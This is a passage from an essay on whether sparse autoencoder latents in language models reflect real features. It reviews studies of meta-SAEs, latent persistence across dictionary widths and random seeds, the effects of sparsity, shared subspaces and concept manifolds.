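The number of meta-latents was a choice, like the width of an ordinary SAE. Bart and colleagues chose 2,304 after limited experimentation, based on reconstruction quality and interpretability. They point out that a meta-SAE as wide as the original SAE would simply learn the same latents, so "Einstein" would not be decomposed. Whether a latent can be decomposed therefore depends on the size of the meta-SAE, and the method does not determine which size is right. Bart and colleagues do not claim to have found the true atoms, and they would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width.

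A meta-SAE's decompositions also depend on its training data. In another experiment, Bart and colleagues trained one meta-SAE on the directions of all eight GPT-2 SAEs together. A latent for the word "talk" in the 24,576-latent SAE had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the SAE twice as wide, it had split into seven latents, including "talk" as a noun, "talk" at the start of a sentence and "talk" after "let's". The decompositions they list all contain the same general meta-latent, usually with others added, which looks like a parent and its specialised children. (One child contains only the general meta-latent, so it may be the parent itself, still present in the wider SAE.) But Bart and colleagues suspect that the pattern arises because directions close to those in narrow SAEs recur at several widths. These directions therefore appear more often in the training data, and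 the meta-SAE is more likely to learn meta-latents for them.

Interventions provide another kind of evidence. The SAE has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. Switching off the first and switching on the second makes GPT-2 more likely to predict France, French, Europe and the euro in sentences about Tokyo. By editing meta-latents inside the Tokyo direction, Bart and colleagues changed only the predicted language and currency, while the country and continent stayed Japan and Asia. This suggests that some components have effects of their own. However, they achieved only four of the 15 possible combinations of changes to the four attributes. One of the four involved adding a meta-latent for the letters "-us", and there is no convincing reason why this should change Tokyo's country to France.

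Decomposability also depends on how the SAE was trained. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 large together with a meta-SAE, and penalised the SAE for directions that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. Compared with an ordinary SAE, the mean absolute correlation between latents' firing, $|\phi|$, fell by 7.5 per cent. A score for how well written explanations fit the latents rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale from −1 to 1, and reconstruction error rose by 9.3 per cent. These effects are modest. In a more revealing example, the ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the new one had separate latents for "too" meaning "excessively" and "too" meaning "also". Here the more atomic latents are finer, whereas the supposed atoms of "Einstein" are far more general than Einstein. If atoms can be either finer or more general, we can't use the search for them to decide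 between a wider and a narrower dictionary.

### From "not canonical" to "not real"

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. They conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, because stitching shows that narrower SAEs are incomplete and meta-SAEs show that latents in wider ones are often not atomic. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

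EleutherAI, a research group, draws a stronger conclusion in a blog post, taking the success of meta-SAEs to indicate that the features SAEs learn "can be somewhat arbitrary". If latents are arbitrary, realism about units is harder to defend. But the three parts of the definition have quite different implications for realism.

Realism about features is compatible with narrow SAEs being incomplete. Chemists went on discovering elements long after they had isolated iron and oxygen, and nobody took this as a reason to doubt that iron was real. If realism is true, wider SAEs should find novel latents, since an SAE with 768 latents can't have one for each of thousands of features. Incomplete narrow SAEs are also compatible with Anthropic's conjecture about an ideal set of features, because the conjecture concerns a dictionary of unlimited size.

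Failure of uniqueness is harder for a realist to accept, but they can do so by allowing several levels of description. Bart and colleagues compare SAEs and meta-SAEs to the study of organisms and cells, or of molecules and atoms. Molecules are real even though they have parts. But the comparison only helps if the levels fit together. Biologists can say which cells make up an organism, whereas a meta-SAE leaves almost half of the variance in the latents unexplained.

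The failure of atomicity is the most serious of the three, because it means the combination may be an artifact of the SAE. Perhaps the network represents "scientist", "German" and "famous" separately, and "Einstein" is only a convenient abbreviation for text in which they occur together. But we would expect much the same decomposition if the network did have an Einstein feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate features that always occur together. Einstein is always a scientist, even though "scientist" also occurs without him, so absorption would put some of the "scientist" direction into the "Einstein" latent. The meta-latent for words starting with a capital E looks like a trace of absorption, much like the "starts with S" component in the latent for "short". A mixed decoder direction is therefore evidence about the latent,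 but it doesn't settle whether the network has a corresponding feature.

In the discussion of the post by Bart and colleagues, one reader doubted that decomposability could count against an SAE at all, since it might be possible to train a smaller, lossy meta-SAE even on an ideal SAE. One reply was that ideal units would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing. That is a very high standard, since iron and cobalt share many properties and chemists still consider both to be elements.

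The seed comparison is also evidence against the charge of arbitrariness. The GPT-2 SAEs whose latents decompose so readily belong to the same series in which 94 per cent of latents reappeared under a new random seed, so latents can be reproducible without being atomic.

None of this supports structural realism, which requires relations to persist even where units don't. Bart and colleagues found something closer to the reverse. They replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from ordinary SAEs of 768 to 6,144 latents, then retrained the encoder. The meta-SAE worked almost as well as before, so the units were largely interchangeable. They also mapped relations among the 49,152 latents in two ways. One map linked latents that shared a meta-latent. The other linked latents that were both similar to the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE, with the similarity threshold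 set to give the same number of links. Only about 29 per cent of the links were the same. Similar units did not guarantee similar relations, though part of the disagreement must come from the two maps defining a link differently.

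## Matching latents across widths from 512 to 131,072

A realist about units needs to know what share of a narrow dictionary's latents reappear in every wider one, which stitching doesn't measure. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues reported this share for dictionaries of nine widths, along with a theory of why many latents should reappear. Their work is the strongest evidence so far that units persist, but one of their results counts against the view that the relations between units persist too.

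### Atomic features

The theory has a single postulate. For every input $x$, the network's representation is

$$f(x) = A\,z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i ,$$

where the $M$ directions $a_i$ are fixed, the activations $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero on any input. Peng and colleagues call these features atomic. They also require the directions to be distinct enough that, for some constant $\gamma > 0$,

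$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. This makes it possible to work out the activations from the vector. If two different sets of $K$ activations gave the same vector, their difference would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries and $A$ would send it to zero, which the condition forbids.

Suppose also that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, at strengths so varied that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains them all. The first theorem applies to any alternative dictionary that meets the same kind of condition and reproduces $f$ exactly. Any such dictionary must use at least $K$ latents on some input. If it has exactly $M$ latents and never uses more than $K$ at once, it must consist of the atoms themselves. If it has fewer than $M$ latents, it must sometimes use at least $2K$ at once. The proof links each atom to the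 latents that reconstruct it. If the alternative dictionary always used fewer than $2K$ latents at once, each atom could be assigned a different one of its linked latents, so the dictionary would have at least $M$ latents.

The conclusion is strong for such a modest-looking postulate, and Peng and colleagues remark that a sceptic might take it as a reason to doubt the postulate. The theorem also leaves out cases that matter here. A hierarchy breaks the assumption that every combination occurs, because "is the word *short*" never occurs without "starts with S". Any finite set of inputs also breaks it if $K$ is at least 2, because one line through each data point is enough to cover the set. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Dorrell's calculation that a sufficiently large dictionary can have a latent for each datapoint's direction.

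### What a small dictionary should recover

Nobody knows $M$, which is presumably larger than any dictionary in use. The second theorem, the recovery principle, is about dictionaries that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. Take a dictionary of $m$ latents, with at most $K$ active at once, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It recovers every atom for which

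$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

A dictionary recovers an atom when some latent points in nearly the atom's direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, and the dictionary recovers rarer atoms while still recovering the common ones. Widening the dictionary therefore adds atoms in order of prevalence, from most to least common.

Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a small vocabulary for the view from a window, which usually includes a tree beside a sidewalk. One word for "sidewalk-tree" saves space at first. But to describe a tree alone, you would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", and separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would work better.

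The theorem assumes that the limit on active latents is exactly $K$, that no atom nearly always accompanies another, and that the atoms' strengths vary continuously. Even then, if prevalence falls with rank as $i^{-2}$, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of $m$, so making the dictionary 32 times wider guarantees only about 5.7 times as many. A bigger problem is that with $K = 32$, the proof gives a constant $C$ with thousands of digits, so the theorem guarantees nothing for any realistic dictionary. The theorem is a reason to expect some persistence, but it doesn't predict how much.

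Peng and colleagues simulated data from 4,096 known atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight atoms active at a time, and trained SAEs of several widths with the correct sparsity. For a typical distribution of prevalences, between 94 and 96 per cent of latents had a match with an activation correlation of at least 0.8 in every wider SAE.

A third theorem covers hierarchies in which each family has a parent and two children, and the parent always occurs with exactly one child. A large enough dictionary then has one latent that fires when the parent is present and one for each child, though their directions may differ from the atoms'. This is compatible with the absorption example, where one latent along $a+b$ had a lower loss than two, because that example gave every feature the value 1. If the parent has strength 1 and the child 0.5, a single latent along $a+b$ leaves a squared error of 0.125.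 The theorem's objective also counts only error, so using fewer than $K$ latents doesn't improve it.

### How many latents persist

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions), which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each model, doubling the width at each step from 512 latents to 131,072. Each SAE keeps a fixed number $k$ of latents active. They set $k$ to 32 for widths up to 4,096, 64 for widths from 8,192 to 32,768, and 128 for the two widest, so L0 rises with width.

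With maximum one-to-one matching and a cosine threshold of 0.7, 72.6 per cent of the Gemini directions and 69.4 per cent of the Nemotron directions at width 4,096 had a match in all five wider SAEs. Matching by activation correlation, with the same threshold, gave 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. Latents that keep their direction but stop firing on some of their inputs, as absorbed parents do, would produce such a gap. Both figures are well below the simulated ones, even though the simulations used a stricter threshold.

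Controls for Gemini show how much of the loss comes from width.

| Width | Matched in an SAE of equal width with another seed | Matched in every wider SAE | The same, with $k$ = 128 in the narrow SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

At width 512, 8 per cent of the latents lack a match in an SAE of the same width trained from a new seed, while 41 per cent lack a match in at least one wider SAE, so the change of width clearly matters. At width 32,768, nearly half of the latents lack a match even in a second SAE of the same width, and widening adds little to that loss. The figures for different widths aren't strictly comparable, because a latent in the narrowest SAE needs a match in eight wider ones to count as persistent, and a latent in the 32,768 SAE needs one in only two. The persistence rates are reproducible.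 Peng and colleagues got 57.2, 72.7 and 48.8 per cent when they repeated the test starting from the second seed.

The drop in seed agreement is a problem for the atomic theory, which treats the widest dictionary as the best approximation to the atoms. There is no seed comparison at 131,072 latents, but the trend suggests that many latents at that width would not reappear in a run with a different seed. Latents that don't match one by one could still span the same subspace, however.

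The last column of the table shows that the result also depends on $k$. At width 4,096, only 72 per cent of the Gemini latents have a match in an SAE of the same width with $k = 128$ instead of 32. So quadrupling the number of active latents changes the dictionary about twice as much as changing the seed does. The narrow and wide SAEs all have the same $k$ only in the bottom row, where persistence is 39.3 per cent for Gemini and 41.5 per cent for Nemotron.

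The theory better predicts which latents persist. Within an SAE of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80 to 92 per cent of cases. The association is weaker in the smallest SAEs. This association fits the recovery principle, but more prevalent latents also get more training examples, which would make them more reproducible on almost any theory.

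These figures may not hold inside a language model. Embedding models learn to give similar texts similar vectors, and each vector summarises a complete text. A residual stream vector belongs to one token and also contains information that later layers use. Peng and colleagues call residual streams the natural next test.

### An earlier study of embeddings

In 2024 O'Neill and colleagues had obtained a less encouraging result with SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. They matched each latent in a larger SAE to the closest latent in a smaller one by cosine similarity. These similarities fell as either the width or $k$ increased.

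The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because O'Neill and colleagues started their count from the wide SAE's latents, most of which can be new even if most of the narrow SAE's latents reappear in it. When they started instead from SAEs with 3,072 latents and $k = 16$, they found over 1,100 latents with near-identical directions (cosine above 0.95) at both 6,144 and 9,216 latents. For example, a latent for O-type stars appeared at all three sizes without splitting. The number of near-identical latents dropped sharply at higher values of $k$.

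Their examples also show that a latent's nearest neighbour may represent an unrelated topic. A latent for luminous blue variables, a kind of star, appeared at every size. In the smaller SAEs, it was the nearest neighbour of two other latents from the largest SAE, one for Lyman break galaxies and one for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models of the universe. The three topics have little in common except their similar abbreviations (LBV, LBG and LTB).

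O'Neill and colleagues then traced latents from the smallest SAE to the largest, both directly and through the middle one. If latents split cleanly, both routes should lead to the same descendants. They did for latents that recurred almost unchanged, but otherwise the overlap was usually between 0 and 0.6. Grouping a wide dictionary's latents by the narrow latents they descend from will therefore give different families depending on which intermediate widths are used.

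### Training on different texts

Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on different data, which matters because persistence across widths isn't enough to show that latents are real. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on each of five collections of text, including one built from datasets that draw on Wikipedia and one built from datasets that don't. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions had a match in another collection's SAE. For principal components the share was at most 15 per cent, with a median of 1 per cent.

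The top of the SAE range is probably too high, because some of the collections overlap and one contains all the others. PCA is also an easy baseline to beat, and cluster centres would have been harder. When two principal components capture almost equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate them freely within their plane, so most of the later components have little chance of matching. Still, 26 per cent is far more than chance would give.

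O'Neill and colleagues found much less agreement between SAEs trained on astronomy abstracts and on machine learning abstracts, where the vast majority of latents had no close counterpart. This is consistent with the recovery principle, because two such specialised fields share few common topics. But the principle is consistent with both high and low agreement, so it needs an independent check, and prevalence can serve as one. In the comparisons between separate collections, Peng and colleagues measured how often each latent fired on both sets of texts. In 84 to 93 per cent of random pairs, the matched latent was more prevalent than the unmatched one.

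In the astronomy study, ten pairs of latents also had a cosine above 0.95 but unrelated labels, such as "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". Their activation similarity was also high, averaging 0.91. The labels may have been too narrow, each describing only what the latent responded to in its own field.

### How a parent can disappear and return

To explain splitting, Peng and colleagues suggest that latents in small dictionaries are often "molecules", meaning mixtures of atoms. Suppose the atoms for *pet*, *cat* and *dog* are at right angles to each other, and every text about a pet is about either a cat or a dog.

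With one latent for the family, the best direction is $(2\,\text{pet} + \text{cat} + \text{dog})/\sqrt{6}$. It fires on both animals, so it looks like a latent for pets. With two latents, the best directions are $(\text{pet}+\text{cat})/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\text{pet}+\text{dog})/\sqrt{2}$. Each fires on one animal, and no latent fires on pets in general. With three latents, the dictionary can have one for each atom, so a pet latent reappears.

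In this example all the strengths equal 1, so two latents reconstruct everything perfectly, with one active at a time. The third latent helps only if the strengths of *pet* and *cat* vary separately and the SAE can use two latents at once. Whether the parent returns therefore depends on $k$ as well as on width.

Peng and colleagues found the same sequence for words starting with "a" in the Gemini SAEs. At each width, they chose the latent that best detected such words. The table gives the share of words on which that latent fired, grouped by the words' first two letters.

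| Width | $k$ | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fire in place of the general "a" latent on most words that begin with "a". At width 131,072, the general latent fires on nearly all of these words again, although latents for the two-letter prefixes still exist. The general latent's direction hardly changed between widths 512 and 2,048. Written as a mixture of latents from the widest SAE, it has a coefficient on the "a" latent of 0.91 at width 512 and 0.92 at width 2,048. A cosine test would therefore have missed the change in which words it fires on.

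The theory predicts this return, but the evidence for it has a serious confounder, because the SAEs also differed in $k$, the number of latents active at a time. The SAE with 2,048 latents had 32 active and the widest had 128. When Peng and colleagues raised $k$ to 128 in narrower SAEs, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. That helps the realist, since the parent's disappearance then reflects the limit and not the network. But it also means that the parent's return isn't evidence of what width alone does.

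Recovery generally improved with dictionary width across broader sets of labels. Peng and colleagues used first and second letters, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. In all three sets and at every level, the best single latent had its highest average F1 at width 65,536 or 131,072. Those two widths also differ from the others in using $k = 128$, and a wider dictionary offers more latents to choose from. For the cities, they had to embed questions such as "what continent is [city] in", because otherwise no SAE detected the continent reliably.

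Molecules can also explain why some latents in narrow SAEs respond to several loosely related things. One latent in the 4,096-wide Gemini SAE fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues rebuilt its direction from 17 latents of the widest SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.975 to the original. Here the components are latents from the wider SAE, whereas the meta-SAE split a wide latent, "Einstein", into more general components. Both methods can find parts, but researchers must first choose which dictionary to treat as basic.

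### When too few latents may fire

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied L0 separately from width. They made synthetic data from 50 perpendicular features, with 11 active on average, and trained SAEs with exactly 50 latents. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. The SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many of them correctly, but in the SAE with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

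The mixtures follow the correlations in the data. In a smaller experiment with five features, latents picked up a positive component of any feature that tended to occur with their own, and a negative component of any feature that tended not to. The SAE started from the correct dictionary and moved away from it, even though its L0 was only slightly too low, at 1.8 instead of 2.

Training moves away from the correct dictionary because mixing features reduces the error. In the larger experiment, at an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the correct one 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum. Under that condition, better reconstruction is evidence of worse latents. Raising L0 later in training may not correct them. SAEs that started at an L0 of 2 and moved up to 11 still had many wrong latents,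 whereas those that started at 20 and moved down to 11 learned the right ones.

The correct L0 is unknown for real models, but mixing can be detected because latents that share components have directions closer to each other. In the synthetic data, the average absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose steeply when L0 fell below about 200. Single latents and small groups of latents were also best at detecting labelled concepts near that point. The average cosine is more useful for identifying an L0 that is far too low than for finding the right one, since it is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 for one Gemma layer. Even so, many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including the Gemma Scope SAE in which the latent for "short" absorbed "starts with S".

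Peng and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is close to others for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Peng and colleagues take such clusters as a sign of molecules that share an atom for the region, and infer that these SAEs are too sparse. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports an average of fewer than 300 active latents per token at all three widths. The average could still be above 200, but Sonnet is a much larger model and may need more active latents. Retraining with a higher L0 would show whether the clusters disperse. Raising the width further might not help much, as about 65 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE never fired.

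A low L0 also makes the persistence rates harder to interpret. In both studies of embeddings, narrow SAEs with a smaller $k$ had more latents that recurred at larger widths. If a small $k$ encourages mixtures, some persistent latents may be mixtures that several SAEs learned for the same reason. Persistence would then be evidence that training is consistent, but not that it finds atoms.

### Related directions move apart

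In the pet example, the two molecules have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain *pet*. Once *pet* has its own latent, *cat* and *dog* are perpendicular. So if the theory is right, the directions of related latents should become less similar once a dictionary has enough latents and is allowed to use enough of them.

Peng and colleagues tested this on the "a" prefixes in Gemini. They chose the best latent for each of 23 one- and two-letter prefixes at widths 32,768 and 131,072, which gave 22 different latents at each width. The median cosine over all 231 pairs of latents was 0.144 in the narrower SAE and 0.008 in the wider one. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a typical pair of latents in the wider SAE is no more similar than two random directions.

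This is nearly the opposite of what Worrall found in optics. Both dictionaries have latents for the prefixes, but the similarity between their directions has gone. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one family of spelling concepts in one model. $k$ also doubled from 64 to 128 between the two SAEs, which may account for much of the fall in similarity, given how strongly L0 affects cosines in synthetic data.

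There is also a reason to doubt that these cosines were ever facts about the network. If the atoms are perpendicular and an SAE subtracts $\lambda$ times a parent's direction from each of two children, making up for it through the parent latent, the cosine between the children becomes

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{1+\lambda^2},$$

which is 0 for $\lambda = 0$, 0.5 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.8 for $\lambda = 2$. All these dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, and in all of them the same latents fire on the same inputs.

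## Directional neighbourhoods and subspaces

When an SAE subtracts some of a parent's direction from each of its two children, the cosine between the children changes, but the three directions span the same three-dimensional space for every value of $\lambda$. So two geometric relations might survive when individual latents don't. One is nearness, meaning which latents have similar directions, and the other is the subspace that a group of latents spans.

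### Clusters in narrow and wide dictionaries

The best-known neighbourhood is the San Francisco region around the Golden Gate Bridge latent, in Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes two broader latents, from the SAE with 1 million, that overlap with this subject. One fires on tourist attractions, including the bridge and the Eiffel Tower, and the other fires on transport infrastructure such as ferries, tunnels and bridges. Lan and colleagues mention larger regions in maps of Sonnet's latents: one for biology, one for conflict, and a disease cluster containing smaller clusters for particular diseases such as flu.

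In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison. They trained SAEs with 32,768 and 131,072 latents on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with about 50 latents active on each token at both widths, so a difference in L0 can't explain their results. In the narrower SAE for layer 15, they chose a latent that fires on historical events harmful to humanity. They then collected the latents with the most similar decoder directions, taking six from the same SAE, six from an SAE of equal width trained with an L1 penalty, and 24 from the wider one, which has four times as many latents. According to GPT-4o's descriptions, all 36 concerned wars, pandemics, natural disasters or similar events. On a two-dimensional map, latents for wars, climate change, pandemics and financial crises formed separate groups.

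The wider SAE also had a latent that fired only on Brexit. Its closest counterpart in the narrower SAEs was a general latent for historical movements. This seems to fit structural realism, since the wider dictionary has different units in the same region.

But such maps only illustrate the idea. He and colleagues selected the latents for being close to one latent, so they were likely to be fairly close to each other too. Even the least similar of the 36 have a cosine of 0.28, while the highest cosine among 131,072 random directions was only 0.10. The selection could produce this similarity by itself, since two latents that each have a cosine of 0.53 with the chosen one and nothing else in common have a cosine of $0.53^2 = 0.28$ with each other. The shared theme is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it. It shows that similar directions tend to have similar meanings within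 each dictionary, but not that neighbours at one width remain neighbours at another.

A test would measure how much the neighbours of a narrow autoencoder's latents overlap with the neighbours of the families that replace them in a wider one, with shuffled families as a control. It would use many randomly chosen latents, because a single hand-picked one can't show how typical its neighbourhood is.

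Decoder cosines may not measure how similarly two latents affect the network's output. Suvorikova and colleagues point out that two perpendicular directions can have the same effect on the output if the later layers send both to the same vector. Latents with these decoder directions would be far apart on a map based on cosines, despite having the same effect.

### What a second training run reproduces

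Some of the difference between a narrow and a wide SAE comes from the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that changing the seed alone can lead an SAE to learn substantially different latents. Building on this result, Gerasimov and colleagues examine which latents fail to reappear and whether anything reappears in their place.

They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active on any token. All the SAEs saw the same activations in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. One SAE served as the anchor. For each of its latents, with direction $d_i$, the researchers calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match:

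$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(s)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

Unstable latents tend to fire on word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often fire on phrases and grammatical constructions, such as "so as to". The word "substring" occurs in 39 per cent of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88 per cent accuracy using only the explanations.

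Stable latents also contribute more to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. An average stable latent fires on 0.44 per cent of tokens and an average unstable one on 0.18 per cent. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, and removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to both. In a separate comparison of seeds, Suvorikova and colleagues also found that weakly used latents cause more than their share of the mismatch between dictionaries. The latents that carried the last 10 per cent of the squared activation accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the mismatch.

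If stable latents matter most, a dictionary built from them should work well. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief retraining, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. A dictionary built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one trained from random weights for equally long. These results favour realism about units, at least for the stable half of the dictionary. But some reproducible latents became less reproducible during retraining, so less stable directions seem useful for reconstruction too.

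The amount of instability depends on the SAE's design. With an L1 penalty and a similar L0, only 0.3 per cent of latents were unstable and 81 per cent were stable, although the SAE explained less of the variance (83 per cent instead of 89). In SAEs with a fixed number of active latents, raising that number from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5 to 12 per cent. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, ten times the usual amount.

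### Different latents in the same subspace

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be part of one of several possible ways to divide up a region that every run covers. To distinguish these, Gerasimov and colleagues first measured how many dimensions the unstable latents occupy as a group, using effective rank. The formula is the one Bereska and colleagues used to count effective features, except that $p_i$ is now the $i$-th singular value's share of the total. Each singular value measures how far the directions spread along one axis. For sets of equal size, the effective rank was about 500 for unstable latents and 620 for stable ones, out of 768 dimensions.

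They then measured subspace overlap between runs. The main directions of one run's unstable latents captured nearly as much of the variance in another run as in their own. So the individual latents differ between runs but lie in largely the same subspace.

This is the clearest case so far of structure surviving when individual units do not, though two things weaken it. First, a subspace with 500 of 768 dimensions is only relatively low-rank. A random subspace of that size would capture about 65 per cent of the variance of any evenly spread set of directions, so agreement is informative only for a much smaller number of main directions. Second, both runs reconstruct the same activations, whose variance is concentrated in some directions, and two dictionaries could share a subspace for that reason alone.

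Another of their tests avoids part of this problem. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish a run's unstable latents from its other latents by their decoder directions, then applied it to a different run. The F1 score was about 0.7, depending on the definition of unstable, and was nearly the same in the new run as in the original. Labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.2. Unstable latents therefore tend to lie in the same recognisable part of the space in each run.

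A synthetic model shows how this could happen. Gerasimov and colleagues made 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 with generic directions and 20 lying in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. They trained SAEs on this data using several random seeds, and the SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, but the subspaces they spanned were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

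The intended explanation is that many sets of directions can describe a plane about equally well, and each run learns a different one. This explanation is incomplete, because at the usual threshold of 0.7, two directions in a plane match if they are within 46 degrees of each other. If a run had 20 latents scattered around the plane, almost any direction in it would match one of them. The low match rate suggests that the SAEs had only a few latents in the plane, or that the latents also pointed partly out of it.

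The model also shows that SAEs can share a subspace while missing the definite features within it. The data contain 20 such features in the plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them. They selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, added the reconstruction error back to that latent's contribution, and grouped the resulting vectors into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own latents were. The method isn't practical, because it needed the number of features in advance, but it shows that features can be recoverable from the data even when an SAE reproduces only their subspace.

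### The same test on a random network

To test the structural idealist's explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, a large share of the trained network's latents were stable, while in the random network few were stable and most were unstable. As in earlier work on random networks, the automatic explanations did not reveal this difference.

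So the text and the SAE's training procedure are not enough to make latents reproducible. This is good evidence against idealism about GPT-2's stable latents, although a fully random network is the least demanding control. Because the control concerns individual latents, it doesn't show that the subspace shared by the unstable latents depends on what the network has learned. It therefore supports realism about units more directly than it supports structural realism.

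### Concepts that lie on a curve

Some concepts give a more specific reason to expect a fixed structure beneath changing latents. As the temperature in the sentence "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside" varies, a language model's activations move along a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (by Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues) finds such curves and surfaces, called manifolds, for temperatures, ages, dates and colours in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. These manifolds affect the model's output. When the researchers moved the activations along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly.

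An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways. The tidiest is capture, in which one small group $S$ of latents reconstructs every point $x$ on the manifold,

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert\le\varepsilon ,$$

and $S$ has no more latents than the manifold needs dimensions. (The formula leaves out the contributions of other concepts.) For a curve that lies in a plane, two latents would be enough, and their strengths would vary from point to point. The alternative is tiling, in which each latent fires on only part of the manifold. If the parts hardly overlap, the paper calls the result shattering. If they overlap so much that many latents fire at each point, but no small group covers the whole, it calls the result dilution.

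Width plausibly matters here, because an SAE with more latents available for a manifold than the manifold has dimensions no longer has to use the same few latents everywhere on it. In synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, however, the researchers produced all three outcomes at a fixed width of 512 by changing only the number of active latents. The manifolds were shattered with few active latents, captured with an intermediate number, and diluted with many.

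The paper also proves that a dictionary permits capture if $k$ of its latents span the manifold's $k$ dimensions, the reconstruction is accurate, and every pair of latents in the dictionary has an absolute cosine below $1/(2k-1)$. The proof uses an idealised method for choosing the activations instead of the SAE's own encoder. The cosine limit is also strict. It is 0.2 for $k=3, but the latents for threats to humanity, in SAEs trained on the same language model, all have cosines of at least 0.28.

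In Llama itself, the researchers mostly found dilution. They needed many more latents to reconstruct a manifold than the manifold has dimensions. In most SAEs, for example, some latents fired on calendar years with a particular final digit, and so once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

Latents that share a manifold may not be directional neighbours, since those that capture it can be perpendicular and those that tile it can point in quite different directions. The researchers took the three most relevant latents for each of three manifolds and tried to sort them into the right groups. They could not do this using decoder cosines, but they could using either of two measures based on which latents fire together. A map of directional neighbourhoods could therefore miss a structure that the latents preserve as a group.

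### Comparing the coordinates instead of the latents

The paper next compares SAEs of several designs trained on the same layer, using optimal transport to find the best overall match between their latents. Decoder directions aligned only weakly. Activations on random text were slightly more consistent but still not clearly aligned. On inputs drawn only from a particular manifold, activations aligned strongly. The paper concludes that SAEs preserve the geometry their latents encode together, rather than the latents themselves.

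That is very close to what a structural realist would predict. But accurate SAEs would agree to some extent anyway, because each has to reconstruct every point of the manifold and little else varies in these inputs. An instrumentalist could accept that agreement too.

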